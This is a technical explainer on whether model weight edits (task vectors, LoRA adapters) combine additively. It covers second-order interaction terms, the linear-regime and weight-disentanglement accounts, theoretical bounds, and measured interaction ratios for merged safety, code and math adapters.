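# The additivity assumption in editing and auditing model weights

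## What does it mean to assume that a model's weights add up?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Several methods for changing or inspecting a trained network treat these weights as a sum of parts. Model merging adds together the weight changes from separate training runs. Some unlearning methods subtract such a change to remove a capability, and parameter decomposition looks for parts that sum to the trained network's weights. These methods all depend on the additivity assumption, which is that the behaviour of the summed network follows in some simple way from the behaviour of the parts.

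The assumption sometimes holds well enough to be useful and sometimes fails badly. In experiments from *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), adding two separately trained updates together preserved the model's ability on one task but lost most of its ability on the other. *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (2026) describes a gain on one kind of mathematics problem that disappeared when a second update, for counting and probability, was added at full strength. Whether such results count against additivity depends on which of at least four versions of the assumption is meant.

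### Weights, edits and outputs

Engineers store a network's weights as matrices, but we can also list all the entries in a single vector, θ, with one coordinate for each weight. For the small language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, θ has about 67 million coordinates. For GPT-3, it has 175 billion. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this vector has no obvious division into parts. Any division has to come from either how the network was made or an analysis of what it computes.

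Training history supplies the most common one. Fine-tuning takes a network that has already gone through its main training (the base model, with weights θ₀) and trains it further on a narrower task. The difference between the weights after and before is the task vector:

τ = θ_finetuned − θ₀

A task vector has as many coordinates as the model has weights, so storing many of them takes a lot of space. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed a more compact update, which keeps a weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The dimension that B and A share can be as small as one or two even when W₀ is 12,288 wide. In one GPT-3 configuration, this shrank the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The pair of small matrices is called a LoRA adapter. Their product is a task vector that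 can change each weight matrix in only a few directions. Below, "edit" means either a full task vector or a LoRA adapter.

A language model gives every token (a word or a fragment of one) in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the prompt. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Below, f(θ) stands for a model's output on a fixed input when its weights are θ.

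One can add edits to the base, θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂, where the coefficients α set how strongly each edit is applied. This is the simplest form of model merging, which Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, defines as combining independently trained networks into one directly in weight space, with little or no further optimisation. One can also subtract an edit, θ₀ − ατ, or split a finished network into a sum, θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, however that network was produced.

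The arithmetic always works, because any vectors of equal length can be added or subtracted. Hu and colleagues use this to switch a deployed model from one task to another, subtracting BA to recover W₀ and then adding a different adapter B′A′. Within a single matrix, the outputs add too. With two adapters attached, the matrix turns an input x into W₀x + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x, the sum of the three separate outputs.

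The additivity assumption is a claim about the model's behaviour, but the guarantee covers only that one matrix. Later layers receive an altered input and may have been edited themselves, and the signal passes through activation functions that can distort it or set it to zero. According to Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, the problem arises because researchers define a task vector in weight space but judge it by behaviour, and the two geometries need not match.

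### The origin of task arithmetic

Gabriel Ilharco and co-authors introduced task vectors in a 2022 paper and gave the practice of adding and subtracting them the name task arithmetic. They tried three operations, on several models and kinds of data. Adding the task vectors of different tasks to one base model improved its performance on several tasks at once. Subtracting a task vector made the model worse at that task. The third operation was analogy. Where four tasks stand in the relation "A is to B as C is to D", they combined the vectors of three of them to stand in for the missing fourth,

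τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A),

and performance on task D could improve although no data from D had gone into the training.

The evidence for all this came from measuring accuracy. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) describes the benchmark for image models that came out of the earlier paper. It has eight classification tasks, including car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits. To test addition, the tester sums all eight task vectors and averages the accuracies. To test negation, the tester subtracts one vector and checks how far accuracy on its task falls while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image collection, stays about the same.

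Accuracy is a weak test of additivity. A classifier's answer counts as correct whenever the right label has the highest score, so a merged model's scores can differ somewhat from the sum of the separate effects without lowering its accuracy. The 2022 results established that weight arithmetic is useful but left open how closely its effects on behaviour add up.

### Four versions of the assumption

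The version nearest to the everyday meaning is (a): two edits together do the sum of what they do apart. In symbols,

f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ₀) = [f(θ₀ + τ₁) − f(θ₀)] + [f(θ₀ + τ₂) − f(θ₀)].

This property is functional additivity. Moving everything to the left-hand side gives the interaction term,

f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ₀ + τ₁) − f(θ₀ + τ₂) + f(θ₀),

which is zero when the two edits add exactly. Medical statisticians use the same expression for trials of two treatments. In *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* it is the response rate under both treatments, minus the rate under each one alone, plus the rate under neither. It takes four measurements, so nobody can compute it from the base model and the merged model alone.

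Zhu and colleagues apply the formula to logits. They measure each edit's separate effect at the strength used, so the formula does not require half an edit to have half the effect. An edit whose effect is not proportional to its strength shows single-edit nonlinearity, which can occur even when edits do not interact. In the function w₁² + w₂², for example, the effects of changing w₁ and changing w₂ always add exactly. But if w₁ starts at 1, raising it to 2 adds 3 to the output, while raising it to 1.5 adds 1.25, less than half as much.

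Under version (b), each edit acts only on its own inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues formalized this for tasks whose inputs do not overlap. On the inputs of task 1, the merged model must give the same output as a model with τ₁ alone, and on inputs that belong to no task, it must give the same output as the base model. They call this property weight disentanglement and argue that it explains why task arithmetic works. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) develops this explanation further. The property allows each edit to act nonlinearly on its own inputs, but it requires a way to tell which inputs belong to which task. This is easy for traffic signs and handwritten digits but much harder for a language model, where a single prompt can ask for code and also raise a safety question.

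Requiring each edit to affect only its own task's inputs is stronger than requiring the edits' effects to add. If τ₂ changes nothing on the inputs of task 1, with or without τ₁ present, then the interaction term on those inputs is zero. But the interaction term can also be zero when τ₂ does change the outputs on those inputs. Suppose that on some arithmetic question a mathematics edit raises the logit of the right answer by 2, and a second edit, trained for something else, lowers it by 3. With both in place, the logit is 1 below where it started. The effects have added exactly, yet the benefit of the mathematics edit is gone. So a merged model that has lost a skill, like the two cases at the start, is not by itself evidence of interaction. Showing interaction also requires measuring the effect of each edit alone on the same prompts.

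Version (c) concerns subtraction and combines two claims of very different strength. One is that subtracting an edit undoes it. If the model contains only that edit, this follows from arithmetic, because θ₀ + τ − τ = θ₀. If the model also contains a second edit, subtracting τ₁ still leaves exactly the weights θ₀ + τ₂, but it removes the behaviour f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ₀ + τ₂). This equals the effect of adding τ₁ to the base model, f(θ₀ + τ₁) − f(θ₀), only if the two edits' effects on behaviour add.

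The other claim is that subtracting an edit has the opposite effect to adding it. Starting from a base model θ₀ that never had τ added, if θ₀ + τ is better at something, then θ₀ − τ is expected to be worse at it. Unlearning by negation relies on this when it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee the opposite effect, but it would follow if the effect of the edit were proportional to its size, including for negative sizes.

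Version (d) is the assumption that the whole network is a sum of parts, each of which is enough for its own mechanism. Requiring the parts to sum to the whole rules nothing out by itself. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that any collection of weight vectors, however irrelevant to the network, can meet this requirement if one last vector is defined as whatever is left over.

The further, more substantive requirement is that, on any given input, the parts that the input does not need can be set to zero, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. The requirement covers every combination because removing two parts that push the output in opposite directions could leave it unchanged, even though each part matters. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls the two conditions together the assumption of parameter linearity, and treats it as an empirical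 question whether networks beyond toy size satisfy them.

Methods differ in which of these they lean on.

| Method | What happens to the weights | What must hold for the result to follow from the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Merging by task addition | θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ | Joint effects add (a), to predict the merged model; each edit acts only on its own inputs (b), for every task to keep its gain |
| Task analogy | θ₀ + τ_C + τ_B − τ_A | Joint effects add (a) and subtraction reverses an effect (c) |
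| Unlearning by negation | θ₀ − ατ | Subtraction reverses an effect (c), and does so only on the unwanted task's inputs (b) |
| Removing one adapter of several | (θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − τ₁ | Nothing, for the weights; joint effects add (a), for the behaviour lost to match the behaviour first gained |
| Approving edits one at a time | Test θ₀ + τ₁ and θ₀ + τ₂, deploy θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ | Joint effects add (a), on a scale that matches what the test is for |
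| Parameter decomposition | θ = P₁ + … + P_C | Parts that an input does not need can go in any combination (d) |

### Two weights that multiply

The smallest possible two-layer network has one weight in each layer and no activation function. With an input of 1, its output is f = w₁·w₂. If both weights start at 1, the output is 1. Raising either weight alone to 1.5 raises the output to 1.5, an effect of 0.5. Under functional additivity, raising both would give 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The actual output is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so the interaction term is 0.25.

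Each weight taken alone has a perfectly proportional effect here, so none of the discrepancy comes from single-edit nonlinearity. Nor does it come from an activation function. It comes from depth: the second layer multiplies what the first one produces. The same thing happens with full matrices, where editing both layers gives

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) = W₂W₁ + Δ₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂Δ₁,

and the last term is the interaction. It is a product of two changes and so shrinks fast as they get smaller. If each weight rises by 1% and not by 50%, the prediction is 1.02 and the answer 1.0201.

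On a logarithmic scale, however, the interaction is zero even for the large changes. Each change adds log 1.5 to the log of the output, and the two together add log 2.25, which is exactly twice log 1.5. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that in epidemiology, too, the presence and size of an interaction depend on whether one works on an additive or a multiplicative scale. When two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of those scales. If the changes multiply the output by (1 + a) and (1 + b), adding the effects predicts a combined factor of 1 + a + b, while multiplying them predicts 1 + a + b + ab. The predictions agree only if a or b is zero.

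A claim that two edits "add" is incomplete without a scale for measuring their effects. Zhu and colleagues choose logits, and describe this as "a chosen operationalization of additivity" rather than the only correct definition. Logits are a good choice because adding them amounts to multiplying probabilities and then rescaling them to sum to one, which always yields a valid prediction. Adding changes in probability, by contrast, can give impossible results. For example, two edits that each raise an answer from 50% to 90% would together raise it to 130%.

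Effects that add in logits can combine very differently in probabilities, which are what a user or a regulator cares about. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with either "yes" or "no", and says "yes" 0.1% of the time. Each of two edits multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20, so either edit alone brings the rate to about 2%. If their effects add exactly in logits, the interaction term on that scale is zero. Together the edits then multiply the odds by 400, and the model says "yes" about 29% of the time. Adding the changes in probability would have predicted a little under 4%, so the interaction term in probability is about 25 percentage points.

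### Two edits that do nothing alone

The other example is a single unit with a threshold. It outputs max(0, s − 1), where s is the incoming signal, so the output is 0 until s reaches 1 and s − 1 after that. Suppose s is 0 in the base model and two edits each add 0.6 to it. Either edit alone raises s to 0.6 and leaves the output at 0, but both together raise s to 1.2 and the output to 0.2.

No change of scale repairs this. On any scale that distinguishes an output of 0.2 from an output of 0, each edit has an effect of zero, so the additive prediction is no change and the prediction is wrong. It is also the more worrying case for anyone who approves edits one at a time, because both would pass a test of the output with a perfect score, and the test would contain no hint of what happens when they meet. (A look at s itself would show it, if one knew that this was the unit to look at.)

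The threshold also distorts the results of removing edits. In the model with both edits, removing either one reduces the output from 0.2 to 0. If we credit each edit with the drop caused by removing it, the two credits sum to 0.4, twice the actual output.

Subtracting an edit doesn't necessarily reverse its effect either. An edit that adds 1.5 to s raises the base model's output from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting that edit from the base model lowers s to −1.5 but leaves the output at 0, whereas an exact reversal of the effect would lower it to −0.5.

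## Why does adding weights work at all in a nonlinear network?

Additivity can fail even in a network with one or two weights, and a real model has millions or billions of weights in many layers. Yet when Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added the task vectors of eight image tasks to one CLIP model (a network trained to match images with captions), its average accuracy on those tasks rose from 48.4% to 71.4%. Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning moves the weights only a little, and any smooth function is close to a straight line over a short enough distance. The terms that the straight line leaves out show why this explanation is incomplete.

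### The second-order expansion

Take one output of the model on one input, say the logit of a particular answer, and call it f(θ). Near the base weights, Taylor's theorem gives

f(θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient, the list of the output's slopes with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry for weights i and j is how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. The error is third order in the size of δ.

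Now let δ = a + b, where a and b are two edits. The quadratic term becomes

½ (a + b)ᵀH(a + b) = ½ aᵀHa + ½ bᵀHb + aᵀHb.

The pieces ½aᵀHa and ½bᵀHb are also present when each edit acts alone, so they cancel from the interaction term:

f(θ₀ + a + b) − f(θ₀ + a) − f(θ₀ + b) + f(θ₀) ≈ aᵀHb.

Each edit's own nonlinearity cancelled, leaving only the interaction between the edits. Both come from the Hessian H, but one can be large while the other is zero. For the two-weight network w₁·w₂, H has zeros on its diagonal and ones off it. The edits a = (0.5, 0) and b = (0, 0.5) therefore have no nonlinearity of their own, and their interaction, aᵀHb = 0.25, is the whole discrepancy found earlier. For w₁² + w₂², H has twos on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the same two edits each have a nonlinearity of 0.25 and do not interact.

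*When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version, which replaces H at the base weights with the average of H over the parallelogram spanned by the two edits, a and b. The interaction is therefore at most K‖a‖‖b‖, where K is the greatest curvature in that parallelogram.

Adding edits works better when they are small. Halving both a and b halves their first-order effects but cuts the interaction aᵀHb and each edit's own nonlinearity to a quarter, which is why short fine-tuning and small coefficients help. If only a shrinks, its nonlinearity ½aᵀHa still falls with the square of its size, but the interaction falls only in proportion, as a's first-order effect does. A tiny edit can therefore behave almost perfectly linearly by itself and still interact with a large edit as strongly, relative to its own effect, as a bigger version would.

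The interaction also depends on the directions of the edits. It is zero when aᵀHb = 0, which is a different condition from the edits being orthogonal (at right angles), aᵀb = 0. The edits to w₁ and w₂ above are orthogonal but still interact. Ji and colleagues construct a counterexample in which orthogonal edits conflict however small they are, and the two-weight network behaves similarly if both weights start at 0. Raising either weight alone to ε leaves the output at 0, while raising both gives ε², so the interaction is the entire effect for every ε. The interaction is guaranteed to be zero if the slopes in the weights that a changes stay the same as b moves its own weights, as when the two edits are in parts of the network that feed separate outputs.

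The expansion describes smooth functions, so it misses edits that carry a unit across a threshold. For the unit max(0, s − 1) starting at s = 0, every second derivative is zero, so the predicted interaction is zero, but the actual interaction in the earlier example was 0.2.

The other limit is that the answer depends on what f stands for. Ji and colleagues state their identity for a loss, the measure of error that training minimises, and edits can interact in the loss even when their effects on the outputs add. Suppose the correct output is 2, the base model outputs 0, and each edit adds 1. The output is then 1 with either edit alone and 2 with both, so the effects add. The squared errors are 4 for the base model, 1 with either edit and 0 with both, which gives an interaction term of 0 − 1 − 1 + 4 = 2. We can use theorems about losses to determine whether a merged model will perform well,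 but not whether the edits' effects on its outputs add.

### The linear-regime account

If the terms in H are negligible, then

f(θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(θ₀),

and the model is in what researchers call the linear regime. Joint effects then add, and subtracting an edit does the opposite of adding it.

The theory behind this idea uses the neural tangent kernel, k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ∇f(x′), which is large when a weight change that moves the output on input x also moves the output on input x′. Training a network in the linear regime amounts to fitting a predictor built from these kernel values. The linear approximation becomes exact throughout training as the layers grow infinitely wide, but it often fails at ordinary widths. However, fine-tuning a large pre-trained model usually changes each weight very little, so Mitchell Wortsman and co-authors proposed that such models stay in the linear regime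 and that this is why task arithmetic works.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the proposal on three versions of CLIP's image network. They fine-tuned each one in the usual way on the eight tasks, then put the resulting task vectors into the linear formula, which they call post-hoc linearisation. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the network and its linearised copy would have performed about equally well. But the linearised copies did clearly worse on single tasks in all three versions.

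Despite that result, the nonlinear part might help with single tasks and play no role in merging. So they also ran the addition and negation benchmarks on both, choosing the best coefficient for each separately. The figures below are percentages averaged over the eight tasks.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the base model | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Accuracy after addition, actual network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
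| Accuracy after addition, linearised | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Share of single-task accuracy kept, actual network | 76.5 | 80.0 | 88.8 |
| Share of single-task accuracy kept, linearised | 81.9 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| Target-task accuracy left after negation, actual network | 24.0 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Target-task accuracy left after negation, linearised | 14.8 | 10.8 | 12.1 |

Addition improved the linearised copies between 38% and 52% as much as it improved the actual networks, so the linear regime can't fully explain task addition. Under negation, the linearised copies forgot the target task more thoroughly than the actual networks did, while their accuracy on ImageNet stayed within a point of the actual networks'.

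Linearising removes both kinds of second-order term, those from interaction between edits and those from the nonlinearity of each edit alone. The losses on single tasks must come from the second kind, because there is only one edit. The test cannot show how much of the remaining shortfall comes from each kind, so it does not establish that interaction between edits makes merging succeed.

In the rows for the share of accuracy kept, the linearised models lost between 10% and 18% of their single-task accuracy when merged. Their interaction term is zero by construction, so this loss must come from edits changing the outputs on each other's tasks, and from the reduced coefficients that limit this damage. The actual networks lost 1 to 5 points more. Interaction may account for some of the difference, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of shares are relative to different single-task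 accuracies.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic requires weight disentanglement rather than linearity, meaning that each edit must change outputs only on its own task's inputs. Disentanglement implies additivity on those inputs, but edits can also add exactly without being disentangled, and ordinary training can produce such edits. For example, a model whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is linear in its weights, so any two edits add exactly. But if we train it on the input (1, 1), gradient descent moves both weights equally, so the output on another task's input, (1, 0), also changes, by half as much as the output on (1, 1).

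The same thing happens on a larger scale. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment from random starting weights instead of CLIP's pre-trained ones. Linearised ViT-B/32 models, each fine-tuned on a single task, averaged 27.8% accuracy. With all eight task vectors added, accuracy was 3.8%, no better than the untrained network's 5.3%. The vectors' effects added exactly, but their sum erased the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. The ordinary nonlinear version fell from 48.5% to 5.5%. Since the linearised models were additive without pre-training, pre-training must also keep each task vector from affecting the model's outputs on other tasks' inputs.

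In the linear regime, a task-1 edit changes the model's output on another input x′ by a weighted sum of the kernel similarities k(xᵢ, x′) between x′ and the training examples xᵢ. If the similarities between car photographs and aerial scenes are close to zero, an edit for one will barely change the output on the other. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proved that a linearised model can do task arithmetic if the kernel's eigenfunctions (the basic patterns from which it builds predictions) are localised, meaning that each task uses only patterns that vanish outside its own inputs. When they fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on aerial scenes, the patterns the model used were much stronger on aerial scenes than on cars. Localisation isn't strictly necessary, because patterns that extend into another task's inputs can cancel each other there.

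To measure how far a real model falls short, they use the disentanglement error:

ξ(α₁, α₂) = Σₜ E[ dist( f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ), f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ) ].

The sum runs over the two tasks, and E averages over inputs x from task t. The distance is 1 if the model with only task t's edit and the merged model predict different labels, and 0 if they agree. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, ξ was low in a small region around the base weights and rose once the coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the common experience that merging works best with coefficients below 1.

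A high ξ does not reveal which problem the model has. On an input from task 1, the difference between the merged model and the model with τ₁ alone is

f(θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) − f(θ₀ + τ₁) = [f(θ₀ + τ₂) − f(θ₀)] + (interaction term).

The bracketed term is the effect, harmful or helpful, that τ₂ would have by itself, and ξ mixes it with the interaction. The two can cancel, so the error can be low at one pair of coefficients and high at another. Comparing labels also misses score changes too small to alter the winning label.

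In *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models*, Hazimeh, Favero and Frossard (2024) asked whether disentanglement depends on CLIP's training with captions. They computed the disentanglement error ξ for vision transformers pre-trained on images with and without labels. All the models had a region of low error around the base weights, but disentanglement was weaker in those trained without labels.

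However, the best merging coefficients were small, from 0 to 0.15, and for one model, DINO, the best was 0, which adds no edit. In the other cases, merging gained only a few points over leaving the image network unchanged and training a new output layer for each task. Every model has ξ = 0 when both coefficients are zero, so a low error near the base weights is weak evidence unless edits that small still accomplish something.

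### Theorems on when task vectors work

Disentanglement describes successful merging but does not explain why fine-tuning would produce it. Later theoretical work starts from how training generates task vectors, what happens inside the base model, or the geometry of the task vectors.

Crisostomi, building on *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), explains additivity through training. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, with step size η. If every step uses the full training set, one epoch (one pass through the data) is a single step, and the resulting task vector is −η∇Lₜ(θ₀), where Lₜ is the loss on task t. Adding these vectors for several tasks with coefficient α therefore gives the same weights as one step of joint training on all the tasks with step size αη. This equality is exact for any differentiable network.

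From the second epoch on, the separately trained models compute their gradients at different weights, so averaging them differs from joint training by a term of order η². Suppose a model has one weight, and two tasks have opposite gradients, g and −g, at its base value and constant curvatures h₁ and h₂. Joint training leaves the weight unchanged because the gradients cancel. Training on each task separately for two steps and averaging the results moves the weight by ½η²g(h₁ − h₂), which is zero if the curvatures are equal.

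Crisostomi also bounds the gap for feed-forward classifiers with bounded weights and inputs. The bound grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs. The printed version contains the factor |αT − 1|, where T is the number of tasks, so it implies that the second-order gap vanishes when we average the task vectors (α = 1/T). The derivation of that factor can't be right in general, because the one-weight example has a gap at that setting. The factor seems justified only when α is at least 1, and most merges use a smaller α.

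The exact result also doesn't cover ordinary training, where an epoch takes many steps on small batches, usually with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Crisostomi leaves that case open, along with a bound for transformers. The experiments are still encouraging. Across the image tasks, the accumulated gradient after two epochs had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of the first epoch, and still above 0.6 after ten. Merging models trained for a single epoch worked about as well as merging fully trained ones.

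Even where the theorem is exact, it covers only the final weights, not the model's behavior. Matching a step of joint training is reassuring only if that step improves the model, and a large step can overshoot. The theorem also doesn't rule out interaction, since aᵀHb can be as large for two one-step task vectors as for any others.

*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* looks for the cause inside the base model. In the linear regime, adding τ₂ leaves the model's outputs on task 1 unchanged exactly when τ₂ᵀJ(x) = 0 for every input x of task 1, where J(x) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. The paper proves that this condition holds if the two tasks rely on entirely separate internal features, where each feature corresponds to one column of a weight matrix. It calls this separation task-feature specialisation.

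The proof goes column by column. No column is used by both tasks, so for each column there is at least one task that does not use it. If task 1 does not use the column, its gradient is zero on task 1's inputs. If task 2 does not use it, training on task 2 leaves it unchanged. In both cases, the column's terms in τ₂ᵀJ(x) are zero.

This argument applies to the linear layers of any architecture, which hold most of a transformer's weights. But it assumes the linear regime, and the paper's own experiments use fine-tuned CLIP models. Post-hoc linearisation had already shown that the linear regime is a poor description of these models. The paper also describes fully separate features as an ideal that pre-trained models rarely meet.

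Its indirect evidence is that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are nearly orthogonal, as expected from specialisation. As I read the geometry described there, this is weak evidence, because columns of several hundred random numbers are also nearly orthogonal, and networks with random weights fail at task arithmetic.

*Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) bounds the loss of a merged model without assuming the linear regime or separate features. It assumes that the gradient of each fine-tuned model's own loss is zero and that the loss has curvature of at most L nearby, so moving a distance r away raises the loss by at most ½Lr². It also assumes that every task vector has squared length at most C, and that the merging coefficients are non-negative and sum to one. If the task vectors are nearly orthogonal, the merged model lies within a squared distance of about 2C of every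 fine-tuned model. Its loss on each task therefore exceeds the loss of that task's fine-tuned model by at most LC(1 + ε), where ε reflects the largest overlap between two task vectors.

The result covers any network that meets these smoothness conditions, but the guarantee is weak. As Zeng and colleagues point out, the base model already satisfies a bound at least as good, because it is only one task vector away from each fine-tuned model. The theorem therefore limits how badly a merge can go but cannot show that merging helps. Because the coefficients sum to one, it covers averaging but not adding several edits at full strength. The companion result for negation bounds the damage to other tasks by LC(3/2 + ε) but does not guarantee any minimum reduction in the unwanted capability.

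These bounds measure overlap by the ordinary angle between task vectors, while the second-order expansion points to curvature. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, works out a curvature-based alternative. When we add two task vectors at full strength, the extra loss on task 1 compared with its own fine-tuned model is about

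½ τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂,

where H₁ is the Hessian of task 1's loss at its fine-tuned weights. The formula is exact if the loss is quadratic and the fine-tuned model has reached its minimum. The angle between τ₁ and τ₂ does not appear in it at all. It starts to matter only when the merge also scales τ₁ down or up.

The curvature measure is better founded than the plain length of the weight change, but it has not yet proved a better predictor. In a small study of transformers with three random seeds, Moayedikia found that it tracked the damage from merging no more closely than length did. Geometry also helped only modestly in experiments by Ji and colleagues. They made random changes to the weights of five language models, kept those that improved some task, and looked for pairs that would improve two tasks at once when combined. Averaging the best change for each task succeeded in 26.9% of 525 cases. Testing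 candidates on both tasks and then checking the merged models on separate data raised this to 49.1%. Also considering the angle between the changes raised it to 50.5%, and comparing their overlap layer by layer raised it to 53.1%.

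## How far does a sum of two edits depart from what the edits do separately?

None of these theorems determines how large the interaction term is in a real language model. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues published measurements of it for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They found that it depended as much on the prompts as on which tasks they had merged.

### The additive prediction

Zhu and colleagues predict the merged model's next-token probabilities from the logits of the base model and of the two models with a single edit,

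ℓ_add = ℓ_A + ℓ_B − ℓ₀,

and then apply the softmax. This is the same as multiplying probabilities,

p_add(v) ∝ p_A(v) · p_B(v) / p₀(v),

and rescaling the results over all tokens v so that they sum to one.

Suppose a token has probability 0.5 in the base model, 0.8 after edit A and 0.7 after edit B. Before rescaling, its predicted value in the merged model is 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.12. All the other tokens together have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in the three models. If neither edit changes their relative probabilities, their combined value is 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.12. Rescaling the two values to sum to 1 gives the token a predicted probability of 1.12 / 1.24, or about 0.90.

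The prediction can change if the condition about the other tokens fails. Suppose there are only two other tokens, each at 0.25 in the base model. Edit A moves them to 0.19 and 0.01, and edit B moves them to 0.01 and 0.29. The first token has the same three probabilities as before, but the prediction for it rises to 0.98, because each edit makes a different one of the two alternatives very unlikely.

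Each edit's own nonlinearity cancels out here, as before, so any remaining difference between the merged model and the prediction is interaction between the edits, measured in logits.

### The interaction ratio

To turn that difference into one number, Zhu and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions p and q are. With m as the midpoint between them,

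JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m).

It is zero when the distributions match and at most ln 2, about 0.69. The interaction ratio is

R = average JSD(merged, additive prediction) / average JSD(merged, base).

In the first example above, suppose the merged model gives the token a probability of 0.80 when additivity predicts 0.90. The divergence from the prediction is then 0.011 and the divergence from the base model is 0.051, so the ratio is 21%.

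Zhu and colleagues average over 60 prompts of one kind and 36 combinations of strengths, with each coefficient ranging from 0.2 to 1.2. They average the numerator and denominator separately before dividing, because otherwise a few prompts on which the merged model barely differs from the base could dominate the result.

These percentages understate the size of the effects because, for small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change. A ratio of 9% means that the typical departure from additivity is about 30% as large as the typical movement away from the base model, and a ratio of 2.5% means it is about 16% as large.

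A fair comparison also requires edits of equal length, because the ratio of squares depends on length. In the second-order expansion, halving two edits halves their separate effects and cuts their interaction to a quarter. After squaring, the interaction falls to a sixteenth and the movement from the base to a quarter, so the ratio falls to about a quarter even though the edits' directions haven't changed. A pair of tasks could look more additive merely because training moved the weights less. Zhu and colleagues therefore rescaled the task vectors in each set of experiments to that set's median length. No training run produced the rescaled models, but the main results on code and instruction prompts were similar at the original lengths.

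### Which tasks interact, and on which prompts

Most of the experiments use base models from the Qwen2.5 family. Zhu and colleagues trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 3,000 examples for each task, using three random seeds. The first four tasks were mathematics, code, general instructions and safety. The safety data consist of responses to potentially harmful requests.

The central comparison is between two merges that share the same code adapter. One adds a safety adapter to it and the other adds a mathematics adapter. These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

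| Prompts | Merge | Interaction (average JSD) | Movement from base (average JSD) | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | code + math | 0.0035 | 0.140 | 2.5% |
| Code | code + safety | 0.0166 | 0.197 | 8.5% |
| Math | code + math | 0.0023 | 0.081 | 2.9% |
| Math | code + safety | 0.0055 | 0.186 | 3.0% |
| Instructions | code + math | 0.0011 | 0.063 | 1.7% |
| Instructions | code + safety | 0.0163 | 0.175 | 9.3% |
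| Safety | code + math | 0.0020 | 0.047 | 4.2% |
| Safety | code + safety | 0.0192 | 0.310 | 6.2% |

On code prompts, the ratio for code+safety is 6.0 percentage points higher than the ratio for code+math. On mathematics prompts, the difference is 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. How different the two merged models look therefore depends on the prompts used to compare them.

However, the null result on mathematics prompts applies only to the ratio. On those prompts, the interaction was 2.4 times as large for code+safety, but the merged model had also moved about 2.3 times as far from the base, so the ratio barely differed. Judged by the absolute error of the additive prediction, the safety merge was worse on mathematics prompts too.

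The comparison also held in other models. The next table shows the difference between the two ratios in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Zhu and colleagues planned measurements for the last two columns on code and instruction prompts only.

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 0.5B, all weights trained | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 (3.1 to 9.0) | 6.0 (4.1 to 7.9) | 9.5 (7.1 to 12.8) | 4.4 (2.6 to 6.3) | 4.9 (3.9 to 5.9) |
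| Instructions | 5.3 (3.7 to 6.7) | 7.6 (5.6 to 9.7) | 10.6 (9.2 to 11.9) | 3.0 (2.4 to 3.5) | 5.3 (4.0 to 6.6) |
| Math | 0.5 (−0.1 to 1.3) | 0.1 (−0.8 to 0.9) | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.2) | – | – |
| Safety | 5.5 (3.2 to 8.3) | 2.0 (0.0 to 4.1) | 3.9 (2.8 to 5.0) | – | – |

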